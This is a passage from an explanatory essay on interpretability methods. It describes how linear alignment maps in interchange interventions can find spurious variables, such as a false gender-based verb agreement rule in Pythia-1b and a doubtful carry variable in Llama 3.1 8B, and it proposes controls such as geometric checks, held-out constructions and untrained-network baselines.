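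Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a false rule of English, that verbs are singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. Making this rule appear to fit requires only two unrelated directions in the network: one that separates men from women and one that controls the number of the verb. In a simplified example, let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let v control the verb, which is plural if v is positive and singular if it is negative. Both nouns are singular, so v is −1 for both. The alignment map uses the coordinates A = g and B = v − g. The interchange replaces A with its value from the other noun but keeps B, so v becomes the new A plus the old B.

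| | A | B | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | 0 | −1 | singular |
| woman | 1 | −2 | −1 | singular |
| man, with A from "woman" | 1 | 0 | 1 | plural |
| woman, with A from "man" | −1 | −2 | −3 | singular |

The network never uses gender to choose a verb, but both interchanges have the effect the false rule predicts because the map itself connects gender to verb choice.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map of this kind in the language model Pythia-1b that made verb number depend strongly on the subject's gender. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but a second theorem shows that they can also produce such false variables under stricter conditions.

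The gender rule is easy to reject because the model's ordinary behaviour contradicts it. The other main example is more worrying because the variable is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers accurately, and it could naturally have a variable for carrying a one. Rotations did not reveal such a variable, but slightly more flexible maps seemed to. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two directions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly seems to depend on them. The researchers note that models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

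They also propose a geometric check of where the unaltered inputs lie. For actual number agreement in Pythia-1b, singular subjects were in the region that leads to singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region that leads to plural verbs. In the gender example, both kinds of subject start in the singular region, as the first two rows of the table show. Anyone who claims to have found the number of a noun phrase in a network could run the same check.

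### New inputs and linguistic categories

Another restriction is that the map must work on inputs that were not used to fit it, which can expose a map that has memorised its examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their powerful maps on sentences with entirely new names, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also emphasise new inputs, because they think a good explanation should predict what a system does beyond the cases already studied. They expect such predictions to succeed only if the map uses representations native to the network.

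But the new inputs have to differ in kind from those used to fit the map. The maps for the gender rule and for carrying passed tests on new examples of the same kind. A grammar allows a harder test, because it applies the same rule to very different sentences. One could fit the map for a subject's number on subjects with prepositional phrases and test it on subjects with relative clauses and different nouns. Success would be good evidence that the two constructions share a variable. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the network might follow the grammar in both constructions but store the number in different places.

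Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps that fit known linguistic rules, which would exclude the gender rule. But this restricts what the variables may stand for, not how complex the map may be. "Number of the subject" is an established category in linguistics, as carrying is in arithmetic, yet an unrestricted map could still find subject number in an untrained network. The restriction could also hide a discovery if a network used a category linguists hadn't thought of.

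Linguistics may be more useful as a source of controls. Besides the head rule, an experimenter could test rules that English clearly lacks, such as agreement with the subject's gender or with the second noun. Each rule would get the same type of map, fitted with the same amount of data. The experimenter could also fit the maps to an untrained copy of the network. If the false rules or the untrained copy score nearly as well as the head rule in the trained network, the map is too powerful for its success to be evidence for the grammar.
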